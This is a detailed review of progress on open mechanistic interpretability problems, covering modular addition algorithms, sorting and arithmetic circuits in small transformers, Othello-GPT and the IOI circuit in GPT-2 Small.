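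*The Clock and the Pizza* used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. The first is how similarly the logits respond to small changes in each input's embedding. The similarity should be high for the pizza algorithm, which treats the two inputs symmetrically, and it was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one. The second is how much the correct logit varies among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, as a fraction of its overall variation. This should be low for the pizza algorithm, and it was 0.17 in the constant-attention network and 0.85 in the standard one.

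Fitting a formula to the logits is a much weaker test. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the pizza network's logits, but the clock formula explained 75%, so somebody who had tried only the clock formula might have accepted it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same overlap in artificial data, where each algorithm's formulas explained 81% of the variance in scores generated by the other. This matches the theoretical value, since the best fit of the clock formula to pure pizza scores explains 8/π², or about 81%, of their variance. The clock formula explained 95% of the variance in Nanda's main network, which is good evidence for a clock there, but a figure in the low eighties would not have shown which algorithm the network used.

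The ablations have a similar limitation. Deleting everything except the waves in *a* + *b* would also remove the distance factor from a network that uses the pizza algorithm, and would probably improve its performance. So these ablations confirm which frequencies a network uses, but are weaker evidence of how it combines them.

Item 3.3 still counts as solved, because Zhong and colleagues could state the constant-attention network's algorithm, find it in the weights and intervene on it. As they varied the network's width and attention strength, the learned algorithm switched sharply between clock and pizza. Not every network learned one of these two algorithms. Some ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves.

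Researchers have changed other parts of the set-up and still found sinusoidal patterns. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) used a different training algorithm on a network whose neurons square their inputs, and the learned weights were sinusoidal. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) restricted the weights to two or three values and found similar Fourier algorithms, though they were noisier and harder to interpret. Neither paper tested GELU, the change proposed in item 3.23. Using GELU would probably change little, but nobody seems to have published a test.

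Zhong and colleagues also provide part of an answer to 3.26. They isolated the circles with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most. Each pair of components they kept was a circle, so PCA recovers much of the structure without assuming Fourier waves. But it can also pick out circles that hardly matter. Three of the circles in the pizza network's embedding gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own, while the other three gave 99.7%. The sixth embedding frequency in Nanda and colleagues' network, which the rest of the network barely used, would be misleading in the same way. Nanda and colleagues had sorted the neurons into clusters by frequency, but they used Fourier transforms, which assume the structure in advance. The comparison of general-purpose techniques that 3.25 requested would show whether someone who didn't already know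 the algorithm could find it.

### Other operations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the analysis from addition to groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a polygon or the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Unlike in addition, the order of the operations can matter. Mathematicians study groups through representations, which assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations.

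Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by multiplying the result by the inverse of *c*'s matrix and summing the diagonal entries. The sum is largest when *c* is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations and the sum is 2cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), twice the clock score. The Fourier algorithm is a special case of this one, with each frequency *k* corresponding to one representation.

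They tested this on an MLP trained to combine reorderings of five objects. The MLP used two of the six non-trivial representations that they tracked. These two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using them alone cut the test loss by 70%. Ablating the rest of the logits made no difference to the loss. The ablations support the proposal, but the wrong formula can explain close to 84.8% of the variance in a pizza network, so another mechanism is harder to rule out here than for addition, where the figure was 95%.

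For subtraction (3.4), the rotation algorithm only has to turn the other way for *b*, which means flipping the sign of one sine. The pizza algorithm is harder to adapt, because a network that uses the same embedding for both inputs and only their midpoint can't distinguish 3 − 4 from 4 − 3. The relevant published work is *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), which a volunteer had logged under 3.11. It compares modular addition, subtraction and multiplication, and notes that not all modular operations have an algorithm that can be written down and checked as the one for addition can.

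The paper therefore uses two statistics that don't require a known algorithm. One measures how few frequencies dominate a layer, and it tracks grokking well for addition. The other measures whether the waves are mostly of one kind, cosines or sines, as is common in multiplication. These statistics show that the operations produce different patterns in the weights, but they cannot by themselves show whether a network trained on two operations reuses one circuit or stores two in superposition, which was the question in problem 3.11.

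### One algorithm or several?

Several later papers claim that the solutions have more in common than the clock and pizza suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes them all as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, the theorem implies that any number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders on division by 3 and by 5. Each remainder alone matches several numbers in that range, but only one number matches both.

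A network that adds modulo 59 can't do this exactly, because 59 is prime, but it can come close. A neuron with frequency 15 peaks every 59/15 = 3.93 numbers, so if it fires strongly on one number, it also fires strongly on the numbers 4 above and 4 below. The neurons of each frequency narrow the answer to a roughly evenly spaced set, and the answer is the one number that the sets for the different frequencies have in common. The paper found this pattern in both one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks and a clock network.

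This doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues. The two kinds of network combine their frequencies in the same way but compute each frequency's contribution differently. This difference makes pizza networks less reliable on inputs that are far apart. Whether the two kinds use one algorithm depends on how detailed a description one wants.

Other work tries to derive the solution instead of finding it in trained weights. Morwani and colleagues did this in 2024 by studying the margin, the gap between the right logit and the highest wrong one for weights of a given size. Training tends to widen the margin, and the Fourier solution makes it as large as possible in the networks they analysed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, from 2026, examines how ReLU neurons produce the products. Each neuron gives a noisy signal at one frequency, with its waves shifted. The shifts are spread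 evenly across neurons, so the errors cancel when the network adds up many neurons. The paper proves that the total approximates a function that picks out the right answer, though imperfectly.

### Why these frequencies, and when?

Item 5.5 is about why a network settles on, say, the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The task itself can't favour any one frequency. If *a* + *b* = *c* modulo 113, the same holds after multiplying all three numbers by any number that isn't a multiple of 113, and relabelling the numbers this way can turn any frequency into any other. Some combinations of frequencies separate the answers better than others, but the choice must otherwise come from the random starting weights or from which sums were in the training set.

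Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in the random seed, and each used a different set of three or four frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues found that which representations a network used, how many it used and the order in which they appeared all varied between runs. They concluded that networks share a general method but that its details are arbitrary.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves, for a simplified model of training, that frequencies compete within each neuron. The winner depends on how strong each frequency is at the start and on how well its waves line up. This explains which frequency wins in each neuron, but it may miss some interaction between neurons. In the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied, pairs that were nearly opposite on a main circle were close together on its weaker companion, so the weaker circles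 were not a random selection. They conjecture that the companions form early to cover the main circles' weak spots, and that weight decay later makes the companions irrelevant. A similar process could explain the mid-training switches that Nanda mentioned in 5.5.

Item 5.4 is to predict when grokking will happen, if possible without using information from the future. The restricted loss gives a warning because it falls well before test accuracy rises, but computing it requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, which is information from the future. To avoid this, Nanda and colleagues suggested in a footnote computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest. This requires knowing only that the solution will be some set of waves, but it still wouldn't help on a task that nobody has solved.

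Even with such a measure, nobody can predict when a network will generalise. Nanda and colleagues' five main runs all finished memorising by about epoch 1,400 but generalised at different times. The team wrote that they had no general notion of a critical threshold that would let them predict the transition. The conditions for grokking also vary with the set-up. In their networks, the delay vanished when 60% of the sums were used for training, whereas *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports grokking with 75% and twice the weight decay.

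Items 5.3 and 5.6 have had less attention. Nanda had noticed that the phases are clearly visible in a plot of the first two principal components of the logits or weights over the course of training, and 5.3 is to explain why. Two papers on the order of events are relevant, though neither addresses the plot. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) observes that the output weights usually form a visible circle before the embedding settles into one. *Clustering and Alignment* attributes the circles and grids that form in a two-dimensional embedding to simple forces between pairs of numbers.

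The closest work to problem 5.6 is *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which claims that the choice of learning rule (the procedure that updates the weights) selects among the solutions. The learning rule did not select between clocks and pizzas, since every network in the paper was clock-like by Zhong and colleagues' distance measure, with values between 0.976 and 0.990. Adding the restricted loss to the training objective, as 5.6 suggests, would be a more direct intervention. This would require choosing the frequencies in advance, so it would also test whether a network can use any set of frequencies it is given.

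## What happened to the other small algorithmic tasks?

Modular addition accounts for six of the 33 items in category 3. The other 27 are about explaining small networks that sort, do ordinary arithmetic, search graphs or predict moves in a board game. Items 5.1 and 5.2, on training dynamics, also fit here because they concern how a network learns to add.

| Item | Task | Outcome | Main evidence |
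|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 3.2 | Sort lists of fixed or varying length | Partly solved | Weights read directly |
| 3.5 | Take the minimum or maximum of two numbers | Solved | Proofs |
| 3.6 | Permute a list | Logged only | |
| 3.7 | Continue a Fibonacci-style sequence | Untouched | |
| 3.8 | Add and subtract five-digit numbers | Partly solved | Ablation |
| 3.9 | Predict the output of simple code | Logged only | |
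| 3.10 | Solve graph problems | Partly solved | Interventions on activations |
| 3.12 | Simulate automata | Partly solved | Activation patching |
| 3.13 | Fit a line to examples in the prompt | Partly solved | Hand-built weights |
| 3.14 | Fit other functions to examples in the prompt | Untouched | |
| 3.15 | Multiply five-digit or binary numbers | Partly solved | Activation patching |
| 3.16 | Find induction heads in a model of repeated random tokens | Solved | Weights and ablation |
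| 3.18, 3.19, 3.22 | Build a toy version of IOI | Partly solved | Weights read directly |
| 3.20, 3.31, 3.32 | Explain Othello-GPT, its circuits and its neurons | Partly solved | Edits to activations |
| 3.21 | Attend to the previous token using rotary position encoding | Logged only | |
| 3.24 | Explain how networks memorise | Partly solved | Toy networks |
| 3.33 | Use Othello-GPT to test conjectures about transformers | Untouched | |
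| 5.1, 5.2 | Explain why an adding network learns its digits in separate jumps, and in that order | Partly solved | Loss curves |

"Logged only" means that the tracker has an entry but the entry doesn't show that anyone explained the network. The table omits 3.17, 3.28, 3.29 and 3.30 because they are open-ended, and 3.27 because it repeats 6.2.

The mechanism in 3.16 was known before the list appeared. If the sums in 3.7 wrap around, each prediction is a modular addition, which may be why nobody pursued it. For 3.24, Anthropic researchers showed in early 2023 that a toy network trained on few examples stores the individual examples rather than the features they share. For the toy IOI items, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that one layer with two heads can do a symbolic version of the task. GPT-2 Small uses more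 than twenty heads for the task, so the toy model does not reproduce its circuit.

### Sorting with one attention head

The work logged for problem 3.1 is a hackathon entry, *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*. Its model has one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and it sorts lists without repeated numbers. The head attends to numbers in the unsorted list that are greater than the last one written, with more weight on those closest to it. Models with more heads learned more complex algorithms.

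Qi and Zhong found the same rule at a four-day boot camp in January 2023. Their model had about 15,000 parameters and sorted ten different numbers between 0 and 14, getting all 3,003 possible sets right. They read the rule off two matrices, one giving the attention between each pair of tokens and the other giving the logits that each attended token contributes. Attention went mostly to numbers larger than the last one written, favoring the smaller ones, and each attended number raised its own logit the most.

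The rule can't handle repeats. Qi and Zhong trained a model on lists with repeats, and it correctly sorted 98.6% of random lists and 96.8% of a harder set. They think it mixes the first rule with a second one, but they aren't sure.

They found the second rule in a model that fills in all the sorted positions at once, without reading its own earlier outputs. To fill position *k*, counting from 0, the model gives each candidate *x* the score

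(*k* + ½)*x* + the sum over list items *a* of min(0, *a* − *x*).

Raising *x* by 1 adds *k* + ½ to the score and subtracts 1 for every list item at or below the current *x*. The score therefore peaks at the first *x* with more than *k* items at or below it, which is the item that belongs in position *k*. These are the scores for the list 5 2 5 and the middle position (*k* = 1).

| Candidate *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
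|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The peak is at 5, as it should be for 2 5 5. The head does this by attending almost equally to the numbers in the list, and each number adds one bent line to the logits. The token that marks the start of the list adds the straight line, and it gets more attention at later positions. The model sorts lists of one to ten numbers, and a search through a million hard lists found two errors.

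Qi and Zhong also tested their guess about the weaker model by preventing a model of that type from using the number it had just written. It then reached 100% and showed the same bent lines.

Both items still count as partly solved. The explanation of the ordinary model with repeats is tentative, and results for ten numbers don't settle how long a list a model can sort, which was also part of item 3.2. *In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that fixed weights exist with which a transformer can approximately sort lists of any length, but trained models may do something else. Later work has looked more at training. Urdshals and Urdshals, in *Structure Development in List Sorting Transformers*, found that heads specialise late in training, sometimes by dividing the range of numbers between them.

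### From a notebook to a proof

Item 3.5 has the most rigorous answer in the category. The tracker lists a notebook on the task alongside Coq files that Jason Gross kept. Gross later led *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which studies the task of finding the maximum of a short list.

One attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Showing how often this works is harder. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, so a computer can run the model on all of them and thereby prove its accuracy. But each extra number multiplies the computation required by 64.

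Knowing the mechanism allows a shorter proof. Suppose the head gives 50 twice the weight it gives 49, and the list is 50, 49, 49, 49. The three 49s get three fifths of the attention, so the network will probably output 49. Whether it gets a list right depends mainly on the largest number, the closest competitor and how many competitors there are. A program can therefore check the worst case for each such combination and, if the network gets it right, count every easier list as correct, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

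Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of this kind and applied them to models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism and usually guaranteed lower accuracy, while more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A short proof can't examine small errors one by one, so it must assume the worst case for all of them, and those assumptions compound. Since this happens even with one attention head and four input numbers, the method seems unlikely to scale to a language model without better ways of handling noise.

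### Carrying the one

*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studied a one-layer network that adds two five-digit numbers. The network writes the answer from left to right, the reverse of the order taught in school, so it must produce the leading digit before it has worked out the columns to the right.

Take 12645 + 31782 = 44427, and consider the thousands digit. The network uses three heads:

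1. One head adds the thousands column, 2 + 1 = 3, ignoring carries.
2. Another head classifies the hundreds column, which can sum to 10 or more (a definite carry), to exactly 9 (a carry only if one arrives from the right), or to less. Here 6 + 7 = 13, so there is a carry.
3. The remaining head checks whether the tens column produces a carry. It does, but this matters only when the hundreds column sums to 9.

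The MLP layer combines these into the answer, 4. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez believe the MLP has memorised them, though they didn't test that.

They tested the heads by replacing each one with its average output. On questions without carries, replacing the head that adds the column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, but replacing either of the others raised it only to 0.08. They also used the explanation to predict an error. In 12645 + 31355 = 44000, the hundreds and tens both sum to 9, and the carry comes from the units, which no head reads for the thousands digit. The network should therefore write 3 instead of 4, and its loss on such questions is indeed high. These questions are rare, since two given columns both sum to 9 in one question in a hundred and a carry then arrives a bit less than half the time. The network's accuracy is about 99%.

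Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, fixed this with a second layer. Before it outputs any digits, the network labels every column as a definite, possible or impossible carry, then changes a possible carry to a definite one if a carry arrives from the right. They reported 99.9999% accuracy and used ablation to assign a role to each of the 36 places where a head or MLP mattered. Seven models that add five-, six- or ten-digit numbers all used this algorithm. That is close to a full answer for addition, although the role of the MLP is again partly conjecture.

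Subtraction is less settled. Quirke and colleagues copied the adding network's weights into a larger network and trained it mostly on subtraction. In one model, 42 of the 48 copied parts still helped with addition, 40 also helped with subtractions that have a positive answer, and 29 with those that have a negative one. This is relevant to item 3.11, on whether a network reuses circuits across tasks, but the reuse here is partly built in because the network started with the adding circuit. They claimed only progress towards verifying these mixed models.

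The loss curves partly answer 5.1 and 5.2. The network computes each digit more or less separately, so each has its own drop in loss. It learns the units digit first, which needs no carry. Within the other digits, it learns plain column sums before carries, which depend on them, and learns chains of carries last because they are rare. Quirke and Barez could not fully explain why it learns the ten-thousands digit faster than the middle ones.

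Pretrained language models appear to make a similar compromise, looking one digit ahead for a carry (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, *The Lookahead Limitation*, 2025).

### Trees, graphs and automata

The papers logged for 3.10 and 3.12 fit the items poorly. Under 3.10, graph problems, the tracker links *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024). It proves how deep or wide a transformer must be to solve various graph problems. For example, the depth needed to decide whether a graph is connected grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. The paper doesn't reverse-engineer a trained network, so it only resembles what Nanda wanted.

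*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) is logged under 3.12 but is a better answer to 3.10. It studies a network trained to find the path from the root of a tree to a goal, given a shuffled list of edges. The network gets nearly all unseen trees right. It works backwards from the goal, with one layer finding the goal's parent, the next finding the parent's parent, and so on. Since the number of layers limits how far this can go, the network also climbs from other points in the tree in parallel, stores the partial paths at spare tokens and joins them up later. Interventions on the activations support this account. The paper covers only trees, so 3.10 is partly solved.

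An automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. Problem 3.12 is whether trained networks simulate automata the way theory predicts. In theory, a transformer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so cover eight steps in three layers. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) tested this for one family of automata, using language models that track a series of swaps, and found a partial match. Some models did roughly what the theory describes. Others first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the arrangements, and then combined the steps in pairs.

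### Why multiplication was harder

In long multiplication, column *k* adds up every product of digits whose positions sum to *k*, plus the carry from the column before. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, giving 408. With four-digit numbers, a middle column adds four products, and its carry depends on every column to its right. In addition a column carries 0 or 1, but in multiplication Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) found carries as large as 30 in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*.

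The tracker has nothing for 3.15, but several groups have worked on it since. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) first studied multiplication of five-digit numbers by one-digit numbers. Their three-head network divides the work much as Quirke and Barez's adder does, with separate heads for products and carries, and ablating a head impaired the part of the task it handled. Like the adder, the network fails on long chains of carries, such as in 47134 × 9. Writing the answer backwards, units first, as Nanda had suggested trying for addition, raised accuracy from 89.8% to 99.3%. Qiu and colleagues later reported over 99.9% accuracy on multiplying two five-digit numbers with a tiny transformer.

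*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres et al., 2025) compares a two-layer network that fails at four-digit multiplication with one that succeeds. The failing network, trained in the ordinary way, got about 1% of whole answers right, although 81% of its individual digits were correct. Its accuracy on the middle digits never improved, and a 12-layer network did no better. The successful network first trained on worked solutions, and the researchers removed a few more steps each epoch until only the question and answer remained. It reached 100% accuracy.

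In that network, first-layer heads each attend to one pair of digits at a time and store the pair's product at an earlier token. Second-layer heads collect the products that a given answer digit needs. Bai and colleagues supported this by examining attention patterns, using probes that recovered the running total, and varying single input digits to see which answer digits changed. They call the result a partial reverse-engineering and did not ablate the heads. To test their diagnosis of the failing network, they added a training term that rewarded two heads for predicting the running total, and a two-layer network then learned the task to 99% without any worked solutions.

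Bai and colleagues think ordinary training gets stuck because each middle digit depends on so many distant inputs. Two papers from 2026 challenge this. Satariyan and colleagues put a space between the digits, and a six-layer transformer's accuracy went from 1% to 89% with no other help. They suggest that a space gives the model a position whose only job is to prepare the next digit. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they ran the version without spaces only once, and other seeds with spaces reached 78% and 80%. They also used about twelve times as many training examples as Bai and colleagues. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that ordinary training can't find the long-range connections.

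Satariyan and colleagues also have the best causal evidence about the carry. At the space before an answer digit, the activations lie on a ring, and the position around the ring encodes the incoming carry. They patched the activation at that space between questions with the same column sum but different carries. When they patched after the fifth of the six layers, the digit in one middle column changed to match the new carry in 84% of cases. The effect was only partial for the next three columns, because the network first computes some carries at a neighbouring position. They didn't identify the heads that move the carry, and their test can't distinguish the carry from the column's total including the carry.

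Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, goes further and claims that the long-range difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a row. Wei lays out the products of binary digits on a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A 321-parameter network that repeatedly applies one local rule learned from numbers of up to six bits, then got every test right, up to 4,096 bits. Transformers given the same grid learned one step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it. The grid contains every partial product, so the network only has to line them up and carry. The result shows that the difficulty depends on the layout and the architecture, but it doesn't explain how a transformer that can multiply does it.

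*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) also proves that two learned controllers, which write out partial products row by row, multiply binary numbers of any length exactly. Multiplying step by step is easier than producing the answer in one pass, as a network must. Item 3.15 is therefore partly solved, but the trained network's full multiplication circuit is still missing.

### Learning a line from examples

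In item 3.13, a transformer sees a series of pairs (*x*, *y*) that follow *y* = *Ax* + *b*, with new values of *A* and *b* in each prompt, and has to predict the next *y*. Much of the answer had appeared in the weeks before Nanda's post. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues built attention weights by hand that perform one step of gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, on the examples in the prompt.

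For *y* = *wx*, one step of gradient descent from *w* = 0 gives *w* = η(*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + …), where η is the step size. The prediction for a new *x* is then a sum of the *y* values, each weighted by η times its *x* times the new *x*. An attention head without the usual normalisation of its weights computes this kind of sum. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, *w* is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, which correctly predicts 6 for *x* = 3. With (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same η gives *w* = 4 instead of 2, so the step size has to suit the data or the network needs more layers to take more steps.

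Trained one-layer networks of this simplified type closely matched the hand-built weights. It is less clear what deeper, standard transformers do. Akyürek and colleagues, also in late 2022, found that as a model grows, its predictions shift from resembling gradient descent most closely towards resembling exact least-squares fitting. Many methods give nearly the same line, so matching predictions is weak evidence about which method a network uses, much as a clock formula can fit a pizza network. Nobody seems to have reverse-engineered a trained model for problem 3.14, which covers sparse linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees.

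### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of random legal moves. They never gave the network the rules or a picture of the board, yet it almost always predicted legal moves.

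They then trained probes to recover the colour of each square from the activations. Linear probes did badly, but probes with a hidden layer did well. When they edited the activations so that a probe read a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This suggests that the network uses its record of the board to predict moves.

Item 3.20 is to find the features behind the probes. Nanda found a simpler description in early 2023 and later published it with Lee and Wattenberg in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network linearly represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Suppose one direction stands for "square C4 is mine". A black disc on C4 puts the activations on the positive side of that direction on black's turn and on the negative side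 on white's turn. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its answer every move, which it can't do. When Nanda and his co-authors pushed the activations along these directions, the predicted moves changed as expected, so the simpler description passed the same causal test.

This explains what the network represents, but not how it works out the board. The network can't replay the game in order, because information passes through at most eight layers and a game can last sixty moves. In July 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* proposed that the network uses many local rules in parallel. One rule might be that if a player moves to A4 when the opponent has discs on B4 and C4 and the player has one on D4, then B4 and C4 change colour. Some individual neurons fire on such patterns, and removing them made the network worse on those patterns.

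The two accounts are compatible, since a network can hold an accurate board and compute it with a collection of shortcuts. But the second account changes what solving the problem would involve, because an explanation of Othello-GPT may be a list of thousands of rules, whereas one of modular addition fits in a formula. Nobody has published a complete list or shown how much of the network's accuracy it would reproduce by itself, and it isn't clear how overlapping rules combine when they conflict. The questions about neurons and circuits (3.31 and 3.32) therefore have only partial answers. Nobody seems to have directly attempted item 3.33, which proposed using Othello-GPT to study questions such as how transformers free up space in the residual stream.

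## Which circuits were found in pretrained language models?

In Category 2 problems, the researcher takes a language model already trained on ordinary text, picks something it does well, and looks for the parts responsible. In the algorithmic problems, the researcher instead trains a small network to do one task. In 2022, Nanda counted perhaps three well-understood circuits in pretrained language models and wanted at least twenty.

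| Items | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 2.3 | Continue common sequences and numbered lists | Partly solved |
| 2.4 | Complete three-letter acronyms | Solved |
| 2.7, 2.10 | Recall facts and memorised text | Partly solved |
| 2.12 | Choose the right pronoun | Partly solved |
| 2.14, 2.16 | Close brackets and choose methods in code | Partly solved |
| 2.18 | Check for the IOI circuit in retrained copies of GPT-2 Small | Logged only |
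| 2.19, 2.20, 2.24, 2.25 | Explain how models compensate for removed heads | Partly solved |
| 2.23 | Explain the name-copying heads outside IOI | Partly solved |
| 2.29, 2.30, 2.32 | Explain surplus induction heads, the first MLP layer and memory clean-up | Partly solved |
| 2.34, 2.35 | Explain translation heads and fancier induction heads | Partly solved |
| 2.36 | Explain few-shot learning | Partly solved |
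| 2.37 | Explain two-digit addition | Partly solved |
| 2.38 | Explain the residual stream's unusually large coordinates | Partly solved |
| 2.1, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 2.9, 2.11, 2.15, 2.21, 2.22, 2.26, 2.27, 2.28, 2.31, 2.33 | Various | No known work |

The table omits problems 2.13 and 2.17, which are open-ended. Work on them has found a circuit in GPT-2 Small that chooses a later year than one already mentioned, and a circuit for Python docstrings in a small attention-only model.

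### The IOI circuit, head by head

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 Small on sentences made by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference was 3.56. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Researchers number heads by layer and by position within the layer, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer.

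They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. Path patching replaces one head's output with its output on another sentence, but lets the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the logits or a particular later head. Here the other sentence contained three unrelated names, so there was no repeated name to detect.

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the heads do the following.

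| Head type | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 9 across the first three types | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Induction | | Second "John" | "went" | Signals that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Duplicate token | | Second "John" | First "John" | Sends the same signal by a shorter route |
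| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Varies | Copies names if the name movers are missing |

The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. These heads pass on which name occurred twice and the position where it first occurred. The position matters more, and it acts as a pointer that steers later heads' attention away from that spot. Wang and colleagues traced this pointer back to the induction and duplicate token heads.

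The name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name on average. To check whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues used the weights to calculate what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Replacing every head outside the circuit with its average output preserved 87% of the model's logit difference. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should then do equally badly. This held for random sets of heads and for whole head types. But a search for counterexamples found sets where the logit differences of the circuit and the model were as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the whole original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out something that the model can use.

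The role of the MLP layers is one gap. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them destroyed the behaviour. Explaining why is open problem 2.27.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to find a way to fool the model. Because the circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, they repeated both names by adding a sentence about Mary's day before the clause in which John gives something away. The model then rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their explanation doesn't cover. Problem 2.28 is to find out why this happens.

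### How much depends on the template

Fifteen templates are a small sample of English, and later measurements of GPT-2 Small on the task differ widely. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, whereas *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls the model nearly perfect by logit difference. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) concludes that GPT-2 Small does not solve IOI. In its tests, the right name was the model's top prediction only 13% of the time and scored higher than the repeated name 57% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

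Stricter scoring explains part of this. The average probability of the right name was only 49% in Wang and colleagues' data, so the model must sometimes have ranked another word first. But the 57% and the 99.3% both come from comparing the two names, so the gap is probably due to the prompts or how they were fed to the model.

A language model can use different circuits for different prompts, even when it answers them all correctly. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly, then grouped similar circuits. In GPT-2, the groups depended strongly on the order in which the two people's roles appeared. In Pythia-160M, a similarly sized model from an openly released family, they depended more on the surface wording. Averaging over many prompts can therefore produce a circuit that the model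 doesn't use in full on any one of them.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found much the same indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 Medium as in GPT-2 Small. About 78% of its attention heads overlapped with those for a different task, naming the colour of an object in a list, which suggests that many of the heads do general jobs.

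IOI has become a standard test for new methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes using it to check whether interpretability tools work on Mamba, a recurrent architecture rather than a transformer. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses it alongside the task of choosing a later year and the pronoun task of item 2.12. The "preliminary" pronoun circuit from a hackathon has thus become a benchmark, although it is not clear that anyone has finished it.

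### Why removing a head often does little

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which should favor networks with spare heads.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout, on factual prompts such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the model's top answer. Often a later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer down, pushed less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Models therefore don't need dropout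 to develop this behaviour, which answers part of 2.24. Item 2.25 was to check the same point in GPT-Neo, which was also trained without dropout, so the missing GPT-Neo test matters less than this result.

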